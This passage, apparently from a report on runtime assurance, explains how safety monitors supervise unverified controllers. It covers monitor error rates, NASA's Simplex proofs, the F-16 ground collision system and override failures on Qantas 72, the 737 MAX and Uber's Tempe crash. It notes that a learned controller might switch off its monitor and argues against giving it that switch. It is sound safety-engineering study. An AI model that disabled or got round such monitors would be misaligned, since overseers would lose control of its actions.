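These formulas deal with design faults. A monitor that works from uncertain evidence will also make mistakes when it works as designed. As an invented example, suppose a controller issues 10,000 commands, 100 of them unsafe. The monitor catches 95 per cent of the unsafe commands and wrongly blocks 5 per cent of the safe ones.

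| | Unsafe commands | Safe commands | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Allowed | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |

Of the 590 vetoes, 95 are correct, or about 16 per cent. The monitor still reduces the number of unsafe commands that get through from 100 to 5. Most of its vetoes are wrong because safe commands outnumber unsafe ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly blocking a small share of the safe commands produces more vetoes than correctly blocking most of the unsafe ones.

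With a better controller, a larger share of the monitor's vetoes are mistaken. If only 10 of the 10,000 commands are unsafe, the same monitor stops about 10 unsafe commands and 500 safe ones, so only about 2 per cent of its vetoes are correct. People who see mostly mistaken vetoes may stop trusting the monitor or switch it off, which is why the designers of the F-16's ground collision system took pilots' reactions seriously.

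With 100 unsafe commands, the monitor blocks about five safe commands for each unsafe one. It is worth having if letting an unsafe command through does more than about five times as much harm as blocking a safe one. For half of the blocked commands to be unsafe, designers would have to reduce the share of safe commands that the monitor blocks from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent. They cannot always do this by adjusting a threshold. Wan and colleagues' inequality implies that a monitor with both error rates at 5 per cent needs sensor readings that separate safe from unsafe situations with a δ of at least 0.9. Blocking only 1 per cent of safe commands while still catching 95 per cent of unsafe ones raises that minimum to 0.94.

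### What NASA's proofs establish

The claim that a monitor may be perfect is most convincing when a computer has checked the proof. Slagel and colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center described the Simplex architecture in a formal language for systems that combine continuous motion with sudden switches. They then proved a general safety rule in PVS, a program that checks each step of a proof.

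A designer who wants to use the rule has to choose three conditions. S is the safety rule itself, M is the condition under which the primary controller may keep control, and G is a condition that must hold when the backup takes over. The designer then proves three things:

1. At the start S is true, and so is M or G.
2. From any safe state, the primary controller keeps S true until the next check, and if M is then false, G is true.
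3. Starting from G, the backup controller keeps S true for as long as it runs.

It follows that the system never breaks S, whatever the primary controller does within physical limits such as a top speed.

In one example, a drone meets another flying straight towards it, as might happen between tall buildings. The backup moves the drone sideways. With a sideways acceleration A, moving D metres takes √(2D/A) seconds, during which the drones approach each other at up to twice their top speed V. The monitor may also be late by the interval τ between checks. The backup therefore has to take over while the distance ahead is still at least

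D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A))

With D at 50 metres, A at 4 m/s², V at 15 m/s and half a second between checks, this comes to 215 metres. Every extra tenth of a second between checks adds three metres, so the proof also gives engineers a requirement for the sensors' sampling rate.

In a second example, a drone follows a leader, and the printed formula for the switching distance appears to be wrong because it gives a shorter distance when checks are less frequent. Suppose the follower can fly 10 m/s faster than the leader, slows at 2 m/s² and must stay at least 20 metres behind. With one second between checks, the formula gives a switching distance of 44 metres. A follower just beyond that distance could gain 10 metres before the next check and another 25 while braking, leaving a gap of about 9 metres. The switching distance should be 55 metres. The mistake may be only in the article, because NASA published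 the proof files separately and PVS checks those. But an engineer who copied the formula from the article would build an unsafe monitor and believe that a proof supported it.

The examples also simplify flight. They assume known positions and bounded speeds and leave out wind. The third, in which an aircraft must stay inside a cylinder of airspace, also ignores height. Slagel and colleagues state that they do not address the many difficulties of deploying runtime assurance in an industrial system.

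### Combining proof with testing

Testing, unlike a proof, measures how often the finished system will fail, but it does so inefficiently. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that after n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n failure-free hours is only about even.

Other evidence makes testing much more informative. If proofs and reviews have given engineers 95 per cent confidence that a system has no critical faults, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that n hours without a failure make another 10n failure-free hours likely. A new aircraft type does not need evidence for its whole service life on the first day, because only a few aircraft will be flying. If the fleet will fly 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing is enough, and ten aircraft flying continuously could complete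 that in six weeks. The first year's service then provides evidence for the second.

All of this depends on whether the initial 95 per cent is justified. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that systems with learned components may not qualify, because nobody understands their inner workings well enough. A simple monitor built by conventional methods can qualify even if the controller it supervises cannot.

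### ASTM F3269 and the regulators

Aviation has had a written standard for runtime assurance since 2017, when the standards body ASTM International published *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior*. The standard grew out of NASA's work with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on automatic ground collision avoidance. *Trustworthy Autonomy Development and Flight Demonstration* (Skoog, 2017) reports that the agencies held a national workshop in November 2015 and that an ASTM working group had a draft a year later. The 2017 standard covered only uncrewed aircraft and offered applicants guidance on providing evidence to a civil aviation authority.

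The current edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021), no longer has "unmanned" in its title. It presents runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for functions that are complex or not built to aerospace standards. According to the AI Standards Hub, the monitor and other protective components must still meet whatever level of design assurance a safety assessment assigns them.

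Vukas, Torens and Wilber, of the FAA, the German Aerospace Center and Boeing, describe runtime assurance as a certification strategy for functions that traditional methods may be unable to certify. Developers also have a commercial reason to want it. In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer (2020) says the aim is for the FAA to accept monitors built to the standard, so that a manufacturer could keep improving the complex function without recertifying the aircraft each time.

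Regulators have so far mostly supported research. The FAA's *Initial Investigations Into Alternate Certification Approaches Using Run-Time Assurance* (2019) looked at autopilots for small aircraft. *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*, which NASA and the FAA sought from industry, applied run-time assurance to a hypothetical electric aircraft that takes off vertically. NASA's advice, in Brat and Pai's *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (2023), is subtitled "Preliminary Recommendations".

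In July 2026, the FAA published a research report on a more demanding case, a learned system at the highest design assurance level. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* does not set FAA policy. It uses the Overarching Properties, a proposed basis for future American certification. Bloomfield and Rushby describe these as requiring developers to show that the specification meets the requirements, that the implementation meets the specification, and that anything extra in the implementation does no harm. He and Schumann say that the European aviation safety agency's guidelines for machine learning list numerous assurance objectives. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, their paper, uses runtime monitoring to help meet such objectives.

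F3269 therefore gives a developer a recognised way to organise a safety argument, but the regulator still has to accept that argument for a particular aircraft. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) find in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* that the aviation literature has relatively little guidance on how the choice of architecture affects safety requirements and how easy the system is to assure.

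### What a proof of the monitor does not cover

Even a complete proof supports only part of the claim that a monitored system is safe.

| What has to be true | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The monitor evaluates its condition correctly | Proof |
| The backup keeps the modelled vehicle safe | Proof |
| The real vehicle behaves like the model | Flight tests and safety margins |
| The sensors are accurate enough | Sensor tests and comparison with other sensors |
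| The condition identifies the real danger | Hazard analysis, expert review and experience |

The last row concerns errors in the monitor's specification. Littlewood and Rushby note that even a perfect monitor is only as good as the properties it monitors. In 1997, for instance, a monitor on a stalled Airbus A300 correctly applied a rule that treated very fast rolling as faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. They argue that assessors should not include such errors in the probability of imperfection, because a monitored condition may match the danger well in one situation and badly in another, and so has a failure rate like any unreliable channel.

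Suppose the monitor is certain to check its condition perfectly, but the condition misses one real danger in 20. If the controller fails on one demand in 1,000 and the misses are spread evenly, the system fails on one demand in 20,000. That is five times worse than the bound of one in 100,000 calculated earlier for a monitor that might be imperfect. The system fails even more often if the misses cluster where the controller also does badly.

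Littlewood and Rushby advise designers to take the monitor's conditions from the whole system's safety argument, not from the controller's software requirements. Critical software usually meets its requirements, so the mistakes are often in the requirements, and a monitor based on the same requirements would repeat them. Bloomfield and Rushby add that engineers often find it hardest to state their assumptions about the environment correctly. Unlike verification, validating the requirements cannot be perfectly accurate, even in principle.

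Using several kinds of sensor can reduce dependence on any one of them. Cofer describes a test in which a neural network used camera images to keep an aircraft on the centreline of a runway. Separate monitors estimated the aircraft's position from satellite navigation, conventional image processing and inertial sensors, and could order it to slow down or stop. To provoke errors, the team trained the network only on morning images and ran it in the afternoon, and the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. The monitors were not fully independent, because the image-processing monitor could reset the satellite-based position and the inertial monitor took its starting point from one of the other two. An error could therefore pass between them.

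Cofer also asks whether engineers can always build a monitor and backup that are easier to verify than the learned component. They can when the monitor only has to compare a position with a boundary. But a self-driving car's monitor has to recognise other vehicles, which Bloomfield and Rushby say is difficult without machine learning. A learned recogniser will misjudge some scenes, so the monitor as a whole has a failure rate and cannot credibly be claimed to be perfect. The monitor may also misjudge the same scenes as the controller. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warn that systems which share data and internal representations can fail together.

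The possibly-perfect argument does not apply to such a monitor, so engineers again need a covariance that they cannot easily estimate. The same would be true of an ethical governor that relied on a learned classifier to identify combatants, because the classifier and the targeting system might mistake the same civilians for combatants.

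## Automatic ground collision avoidance in the F-16

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has been in service since September 2014 and can override the pilot. It needs no learned recogniser because it only has to compare the aircraft's predicted flight path with a map of the ground. The harder task for its designers was to build an override that pilots would leave switched on.

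### Why warnings were not enough

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground, an accident known as controlled flight into terrain. The pilot may be disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Pilots can lose consciousness in a tight turn because it drains blood from the brain. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths and 26 per cent of aircraft losses to these accidents. An earlier article by the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the collision avoidance system, gives the same share of deaths but puts the share of F-16 losses at roughly half.

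Engineers first tried to solve the problem with warnings. Amy Burns, who managed the laboratory's collision-avoidance programme, told Air Force Magazine that the F-16 had received six manual warning systems and that its accident rate per flight hour had not changed. Warnings cannot help an unconscious pilot, and these systems tended to warn too early, so pilots ignored them or switched them off. Another aid, the Pilot-Activated Recovery System, flies the aircraft back to safety when the pilot presses a button, but disoriented pilots do not always realise they are disoriented, as EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* points out.

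Burns gave no figures in the interview, so the warnings may have had a small benefit that the accident rate did not show. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues, 2011) also concluded that any further large reduction in accidents would require a system that takes control and flies the aircraft out of danger.

The technology existed long before the Air Force adopted it. Shapiro reports in *Point of Recovery* that it was fully working in the early 1990s, but that the Air Force halted the programme because of data on disorientation accidents. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the study behind this decision had no denominators for calculating accident rates, so he collected the number of hours flown. He concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted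 too slowly or could not react at all, rather than because of combat or mechanical failure. He also calculated that each dollar spent on the system would save $65 worth of aircraft.

Two F-16 pilots died in collisions with the ground or sea in the last two months of 2014, when the Air Force had just begun to install the system. A pilot whom the system saved around the same time had known both of them, and he wrote to the developers that installing it earlier might have prevented their deaths.

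### One recovery over Arizona

Auto GCAS repeats the same steps throughout a flight (see Burns and Niedober, 2014). Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital terrain map. In flight, satellite and inertial navigation locate the aircraft on this map. The software scans the land ahead and reduces it to a two-dimensional profile of the highest points. It then uses a model of the aircraft's performance to predict the path of an immediate recovery. If this path would touch the profile plus a buffer, the system takes control. Auto GCAS is therefore an implicit monitor, which tests one recovery path at a time.

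In every recovery, the aircraft rolls until its wings are level and then pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity).

In May 2016, the system rescued a student pilot from an allied country who was training over Arizona with an instructor in a second jet. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* identifies him only by his call sign, Ocho. He lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g, and his F-16 dived from about 17,000 feet with its afterburner on. An automatic voice in the cockpit called "altitude, altitude", and the instructor told him over the radio to recover.

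| Event | Altitude | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Instructor's first call | 12,320 ft | 587 knots |
| Second call, two seconds later | 10,800 ft | 613 knots |
| Third call and automatic recovery | 8,760 ft | 652 knots |

By the second call, the jet was diving at 55 degrees. A rough calculation shows how much height it needed to pull out. If an aircraft flies at a constant speed V and pulls n g from a dive angle γ, it loses a height of

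(V²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ) / (n − 1)]

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 652 knots, 55 degrees and 5 g, this is about 3,800 feet. The jet also loses about 900 feet for every second that it spends rolling upright before the pull. Shapiro reports that it descended to just under 4,400 feet, which is a loss of about 4,400 feet after the system took over and fits the calculation well.

Hobbs and colleagues report that the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. If both figures describe the lowest point, the ground was about 1,400 feet above sea level. In that case, the jet was about eight seconds from impact when the system acted, and the recovery used more than half of the remaining height. A monitor that waited until two seconds before impact would have acted much too late.

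A warning at a fixed altitude cannot allow for this, because the height a jet needs to pull up depends on its dive angle and on the square of its speed. Between the instructor's first call and the automatic recovery, the speed rose by 11 per cent. At the same dive angle, that alone would increase the height needed by 23 per cent.

Part of the spare height came from cautious assumptions. Space Daily's *NASA Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F 16 Pilot* explains that the system assumed the throttle would stay at full afterburner and the pilot would stay unconscious. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that the student woke during the recovery and pulled harder himself. The system allows pilots to do this. The first pilot it saved, in November 2014, pulled 7 g and recovered roughly 1,300 feet higher than the system would have alone.

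Auto GCAS returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft's path is clear of the terrain. The instructor did not know at first whether the system or the student had recovered the jet. The two men found out after the flight from a recording of the head-up display, the transparent screen in front of the pilot.

### Acting later than an alert pilot would

Even a perfectly accurate monitor could annoy pilots by taking control just before they would have pulled up themselves, so the designers had to find out how late a recovery must start for pilots to accept it.

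Hobbs and colleagues describe a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles, bank angles and g-loads. The pilots began an aggressive recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort, then rated its timing, its aggressiveness and their own anxiety. The researchers used a measure called time available, which is zero at the last moment when a recovery would just scrape the ground and larger if the recovery starts earlier.

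The designers used these results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that begins with less time available counts as nuisance-free, because an alert pilot would already have acted. Burns said the team designed the system to activate with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds available. In the interview she described the 1.5 seconds as time before impact, but that can be very different from time available, as the Arizona dive shows.

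A limit set in seconds also corresponds to less height when the aircraft is descending more slowly. In the Arizona dive, 0.8 seconds corresponds to about 720 feet, but in a 5-degree descent at 450 knots it corresponds to only about 53 feet, plus the terrain buffer. Pilots can therefore fly close to the ground without constant interruptions. An engineer aboard the final test flight could see dirt rising from the desert floor and reported no nuisance activations, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing*.

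Under this criterion, the monitor does not have to determine whether the pilot is unconscious, confused or looking at something else. Once the time available falls well below 1.5 seconds, the pilot has already failed to do what alert pilots do, so the system can act.

The study measured comfort during deliberate tests, and a pilot in combat may accept a smaller margin. The F-16 therefore has two protection modes. "Norm" has buffers that are adequate for most flying. "Min" minimizes them so pilots can fly very low without nuisance activations, but it gives less protection.

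### Why preventing collisions came third

The developers ranked their requirements in an order that may seem odd for a system built to prevent crashes. The table combines Shapiro's definitions with examples from Hobbs and colleagues.

| Priority | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do no harm | The system must not endanger the pilot or the aircraft | Keep the recovery within the limits of both, and let the pilot interrupt it |
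| 2. Do not interfere | The pilot must be free to fly low, attack ground targets and fly in close formation | Stay inactive during landings, and let the pilot choose the protection mode |
| 3. Prevent collisions | The system must steer the aircraft away from the ground | Roll and pull up when the predicted path meets the terrain |

Hobbs and colleagues say that this order was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. It also makes sense because imminent collisions are so rare. The system has saved about one F-16 a year. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 600 jets each fly 250 hours a year, or 150,000 hours in total, and that the system makes one false recovery in every 10,000 hours. There would then be 15 false recoveries for each aircraft saved. Some would happen close to other aircraft or during an attack, where a sudden climb could be dangerous.

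The first two priorities explain why the system sometimes disables itself. It will not start a recovery during aerial refuelling, when a sudden climb could cause a collision with the tanker. It also stays inactive during landing, when the aircraft is supposed to approach the ground, and when the aircraft is flying too slowly or its angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) is too high, because a hard pull could then make the aircraft uncontrollable. The system alerts the pilot if the speed is too low for a recovery.

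The system also disables itself if a subsystem it depends on has failed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a faulty inertial navigation unit, which could cause the system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Hardware and software tests check for such failures, and the system becomes available again if the fault clears.

In all these cases, the pilot keeps control. That default is reasonable when a capable pilot is usually flying, but it would be much less safe if the primary controller were an AI pilot that nobody had been able to verify. It also leaves gaps in protection, since an aircraft can still hit the ground when flying slowly or with a faulty sensor.

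Pilots can start a recovery themselves, interrupt one or turn the system off. The Dutch aerospace research centre NLR reports that pilots insisted on having final authority, so an early test team let them override the system at any time. Extensive testing and discussions with F-22 test pilots later changed the team's attitude. One problem with an override is that a disoriented pilot may fight a correct recovery. The requirements that Hobbs and colleagues list still let the pilot interrupt a recovery. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) likewise treats the pilot's ability to intervene as part of doing no harm.

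The guarantee of runtime assurance is supposed to hold whatever the primary controller does, and an off switch weakens it. The designers could accept this because pilots want to survive, so they have a strong reason to leave a useful system on. That reason may not apply to a learned controller, so a designer should not give one access to the switch.

Auto GCAS also has no information about other aircraft, so its pull-up could cause a mid-air collision. Burns's team developed a second system to prevent these collisions and then combined the two. The combined system did well in 2017 flight tests, but when the laboratory described it a few years later, it still lacked a data link suitable for operational use.

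### What made pilots trust it

Psychologists studied trust in Auto GCAS during its development. One pilot told them that a single false fly-up, a recovery when no collision was imminent, would probably cause pilots to turn the system off. The history of the six earlier warning systems supports this prediction. Hobbs and colleagues report that winning pilots' trust depended on keeping false alarms very rare.

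The choice of manoeuvre also helped pilots trust the system. The aircraft rolls level and pulls up, as pilots learn to do in training, so they could understand what it was doing and why. A path calculated for each situation might have saved some height, but it would have been harder to predict. Pilots also see converging chevrons on the head-up display before the system acts. The off switch increased their trust too, although it seems to reduce safety.

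Much of this research involved test pilots, engineers and developers, who knew the system much better than ordinary squadron pilots do. Some evidence suggests that squadron pilots came to share their view. AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* quotes NASA's Mark Skoog as saying that pilots resisted the system at first but completely reversed their opinion within weeks of its introduction. Skoog had worked on the system, so he was not a neutral observer.

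Test pilots also trusted the system more when they knew that it was 98 per cent reliable. *Helping Pilots Avoid the Ground* (2007) reported that the system was 98 per cent effective at eliminating ground crashes, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that it can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain. Reliability in tests, the share of crashes prevented and the share of deaths prevented are different quantities. The 98 per cent figure also cannot have originated in operational experience, because it was published seven years before the system entered service.

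The flight tests provide firmer evidence about recoveries. Shapiro reports 103 flights and 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure. If these were a random sample of real emergencies, they would rule out a failure rate above about one in 560 at 95 per cent confidence. But they were planned tests, and real emergencies might include conditions that the testers did not consider.

The tests could establish much less about nuisance activations, because they lasted only a little over 141 flight hours. Even if the system had produced none in that time, the true rate could have been as high as one in 47 hours, which pilots would never have tolerated. Only long experience in service could show that the rate was low enough.

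### The record since 2014

Published counts of the aircraft and pilots saved differ slightly. The Aviationist's *Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s* (2025) gives the latest dated count.

| Source | Date | Aircraft saved | Pilots saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force Research Laboratory article | After the July 2020 save | 10 | 11 |
| Air Force Research Laboratory web page | Undated, online in December 2025 | 11 | 12 |
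| The Aviationist | November 2025 | 12 F-16s and 3 F-22s | Not given |
| Lockheed Martin web page | Undated, online in August 2026 | 12 F-16s | 13 |

The laboratory's figure of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots is the most recent official count, but it may be out of date. Every count includes one more pilot than aircraft, presumably because one of the jets had two people on board.

Sources also disagree about what counts as a save. Two F-16 pilots lost consciousness over Nevada, one in January 2020 and one in July, and both woke during the automatic pull-up and helped with it. The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science (*Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year*) that the pilots' own actions would have come too late, so both are strong cases for crediting the system.

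It is less clear which F-22 cases count as saves. The F-22 has a simpler version of the system, which uses a preset altitude instead of scanning the terrain. In December 2016 the system warned a disoriented pilot over the Gulf of Mexico, and he recovered the aircraft himself. The Safety Center counted this as a save because without the warning he would probably have hit the water or descended below the 1,000-foot floor. EurAsian Times reports that the Safety Center recognises three F-22 saves but Lockheed Martin only one. In that case, the system pulled an overbanked jet out of a dive over Alaska in June 2020.

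The Air Force began to use Auto GCAS on the F-35 in 2019, seven years earlier than planned, according to Fliegerweb's *Auto-GCAS für F-35*. By 2021, 98 per cent of the F-35s in the Air Force and Air National Guard had it. The F-35 programme office expects it to prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the life of the fleet. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported that the Navy would begin to fit it to two more types of aircraft. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025), the Navy had said in a budget request that the system could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 accidents over two decades.

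Older F-16s have been harder to equip because their flight controls are analogue and need extra hardware. Taiwan's upgraded F-16Vs still lacked the system when one disappeared on a night mission in January 2026. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* reports that a computer fault had left the pilot unable to see his flight path or altitude. Auto GCAS might not have saved him even if installed, because a fault in a computer that supplied its data would have blocked the recovery.

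The published counts have a weakness similar to the one Mapes found in the earlier study. They list successes but not the ground collisions that the system failed to prevent in equipped aircraft, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them. Kevin Price, a retired F-16 pilot at the Air Force Research Laboratory, has said that the system "essentially solved the issue of ground collisions" for the newer F-16s. To check this claim, investigators would need to know how many of those jets have hit the ground since 2014 and whether the system was working and switched on each time. For example, Popular Science mentions a pilot in the Thunderbirds display team who died in 2018 after losing consciousness in training, but does not say whether his F-16 had the system.

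The requirements show several ways an equipped aircraft could still crash, most of them with the system working as its designers intended. The pilot might have turned the system off or might interrupt a correct recovery. The aircraft might be landing, flying too slowly or carrying a failed sensor, or the terrain map might be wrong.

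## How override layers have failed

Accident investigations are more useful than a count of rescued aircraft for understanding how an override goes wrong, because investigators can often reconstruct what the software measured and commanded from second to second. In four well-known accidents, an automatic layer acted on false data, had too much authority over the controls, was partly switched off, or fell back on a harmful manoeuvre.

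### False data on Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth was cruising at 37,000 feet with 315 people on board. Its flight control computers had flight-envelope protection, which overrides the pilots if the aircraft is about to leave the range of conditions in which it can fly safely. If the angle of attack became too high, for example, the computers would push the nose down to prevent a stall.

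Three separate units supplied the angle of attack. One began to send brief false values, or spikes, and labelled most of its air data as valid.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 04:40:26 | Unit 1 starts to send false values |
| 04:40:28 | The autopilot disconnects and the captain takes manual control |
| 04:40:34 | The flight recorder logs the first false angle of attack, 50.6 degrees instead of about 2 |
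| 04:42:27 | The computers push the nose down, and the captain's pull on the stick has no effect for about 1.8 seconds |
| 04:45:08 | The computers push the nose down again, less sharply, and the stick has no effect for about 2.8 seconds |
| 05:32 | The aircraft lands at Learmonth, Western Australia |

In the first dive, almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, *In-flight upset* (2011), lists at least 119 people injured, 12 of them seriously.

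The computers compared the three units' readings and normally used the average of units 1 and 2. If either of those two differed too much from the median of the three, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If a unit remained wrong for more than a second, they rejected it for the rest of the flight. But when the 1.2 seconds ended, they accepted one new average without comparing the units first.

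Two short spikes could get past this check. The first started the 1.2-second hold but ended too soon for the computers to reject the unit. The second was present when the hold expired, so the computers averaged 50.6 and 2.3 degrees and got about 26. One protective function responded to this figure with 4 degrees of nose-down elevator and another with 6, and the computers added the two. By chance, 26 degrees was within the range that the computers accepted. Above 30 degrees, they would have switched to a mode without the first function, so a larger error would probably have caused a gentler dive.

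Using the middle value instead of an average would have given about 2 degrees throughout. Airbus had avoided this method because sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the fuselage. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both could be wrong in the same way, and the middle value would then be wrong even if sensor 1 was correct.

Backup computers did not help either. The three primary computers ran identical software. After the first dive, their self-checks detected a discrepancy and passed control from computer 1 to computer 3 and then to computer 2, which commanded the second dive.

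The ATSB lists several checks that would have prevented the accident or reduced its effects. The computers could have limited how fast each reading was allowed to change, rejected values outside a plausible range, or compared the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch. An aircraft in level flight with its nose a couple of degrees above the horizon cannot have an angle of attack of 50 degrees. Airbus had introduced the flaw in the early 1990s while correcting a different problem found in flight tests. The ATSB thinks engineers would probably have found it by systematically examining how the algorithm moved between its modes.

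This was the only such dive in more than 28 million flight hours. Certification rules allowed a failure of this severity up to once in 10 million hours, so the aircraft met its target. The designers had also limited the damage the protection could do near the ground. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acted only after two seconds of high readings, and the computers would have rejected a faulty unit after one second. Airbus later removed the 1.2-second hold and added a check that rejects a unit for the rest of the flight if its readings oscillate or are inconsistent.

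The ATSB never found what triggered the fault in unit 1. It considered that a high-energy particle from the atmosphere might have struck a chip, and identified such strikes as a continuing risk to aircraft electronics. The same concern arose after a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a pilot command on 30 October 2025, sending several people to hospital. Airbus said that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls needed, and airlines had to update thousands of A320-family aircraft. The suspected component was a flight control computer rather than a sensor, so better checks on the sensor data might not have prevented the incident.

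### The 737 MAX: one sensor and repeated authority

The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) used only one on any flight. The MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack, and MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down.

MCAS could move a powerful control surface against the pilots' wishes, so its designers had to decide how far to trust a measurement and how much authority to give a system that relies on it. Designers of runtime assurance systems face the same two questions. MCAS was not itself runtime assurance, because it did not supervise an unverified controller and had no proven safe set or verified backup.

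On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesian investigators traced the error to a repair shop that had miscalibrated the sensor. After the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down as if the aircraft were close to a stall. The captain countered it more than 20 times with the electric trim switches on his control column. Each time, MCAS started again five seconds after he released the switches. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea about 12 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

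On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 read 74.5 degrees while the right one read 15.3. The pilots cut the electrical power to the stabiliser, as Boeing's procedure required, but at that speed they could not move it back by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

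Boeing originally limited MCAS to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement but raised the limit to 2.5 degrees during development so that it would also work at low speed. At about 0.27 degrees a second, the full movement took a little over nine seconds. The limit applied to each activation, not to the total, so repeated activations could move the stabiliser much further. A cap on each intervention does little to limit a system's authority if they can repeat indefinitely.

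The two sensors differed by about 21 degrees on the first flight and 59 on the second, so comparing them would have detected both errors. The revised software, which the FAA approved in November 2020, disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if the sensors differ by 5.5 degrees or more. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract by pulling on the column.

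With only two sensors, the software can detect a disagreement but cannot identify which sensor is right. Pilots can fly the MAX without MCAS, so switching it off when the sensors disagree is sensible. The F-16 system similarly shuts down after a sensor fault.

### Switched-off protection in Tempe

An override can also do harm by failing to act. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car controlled by Uber's automated driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and camera footage.

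| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 s | The safety driver looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 s | The car detects the pedestrian at 44 mph and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 1.2 s | The software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| About 1 s | The driver looks up |
| 0.2 s | The suppression ends, and the software sounds an alert and begins a gradual slowdown |
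| 0.02 s | The driver starts to steer, with the car at 39 mph |

The software classified the pedestrian at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist. After each change, it predicted her path without using her earlier positions. It treated unknown objects as stationary and did not account for pedestrians crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It therefore tracked her for more than four seconds without predicting that she would walk in front of the car.

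Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". It applied whenever the car could avoid a collision only by braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing its deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. During the delay, the software checked the hazard again and looked for another path, or the driver could take over. Uber introduced the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The software gave the driver no warning when the delay began. If the car could no longer avoid the collision when the delay ended, the software did not brake hard to reduce the force of the impact.

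A rough calculation shows that the car could no longer stop in time when the delay started. Within Uber's braking limits, it needed about 41 metres to stop from 44 mph, a distance it covered in about 2.1 seconds at that speed. It had detected the pedestrian 3.5 seconds before the last point at which it could have stopped, so it missed its chance because the software did not predict her path.

Immediate braking could still have made the impact less severe. If the car was travelling at 40 mph with 1.2 seconds left before impact, the brakes would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted force under Uber's limits, and the car would still have hit her at about 31 mph. Under the looser limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber later adopted, it would have hit her at about 18 mph.

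The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled both whenever its own system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and Uber had not yet worked out which system should have priority if both tried to brake. Volvo later simulated the crash with its emergency braking on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

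With these protections off, the safety driver was the main fallback. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one about five months earlier and rarely checked the videos that showed whether drivers were watching the road. The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. It concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

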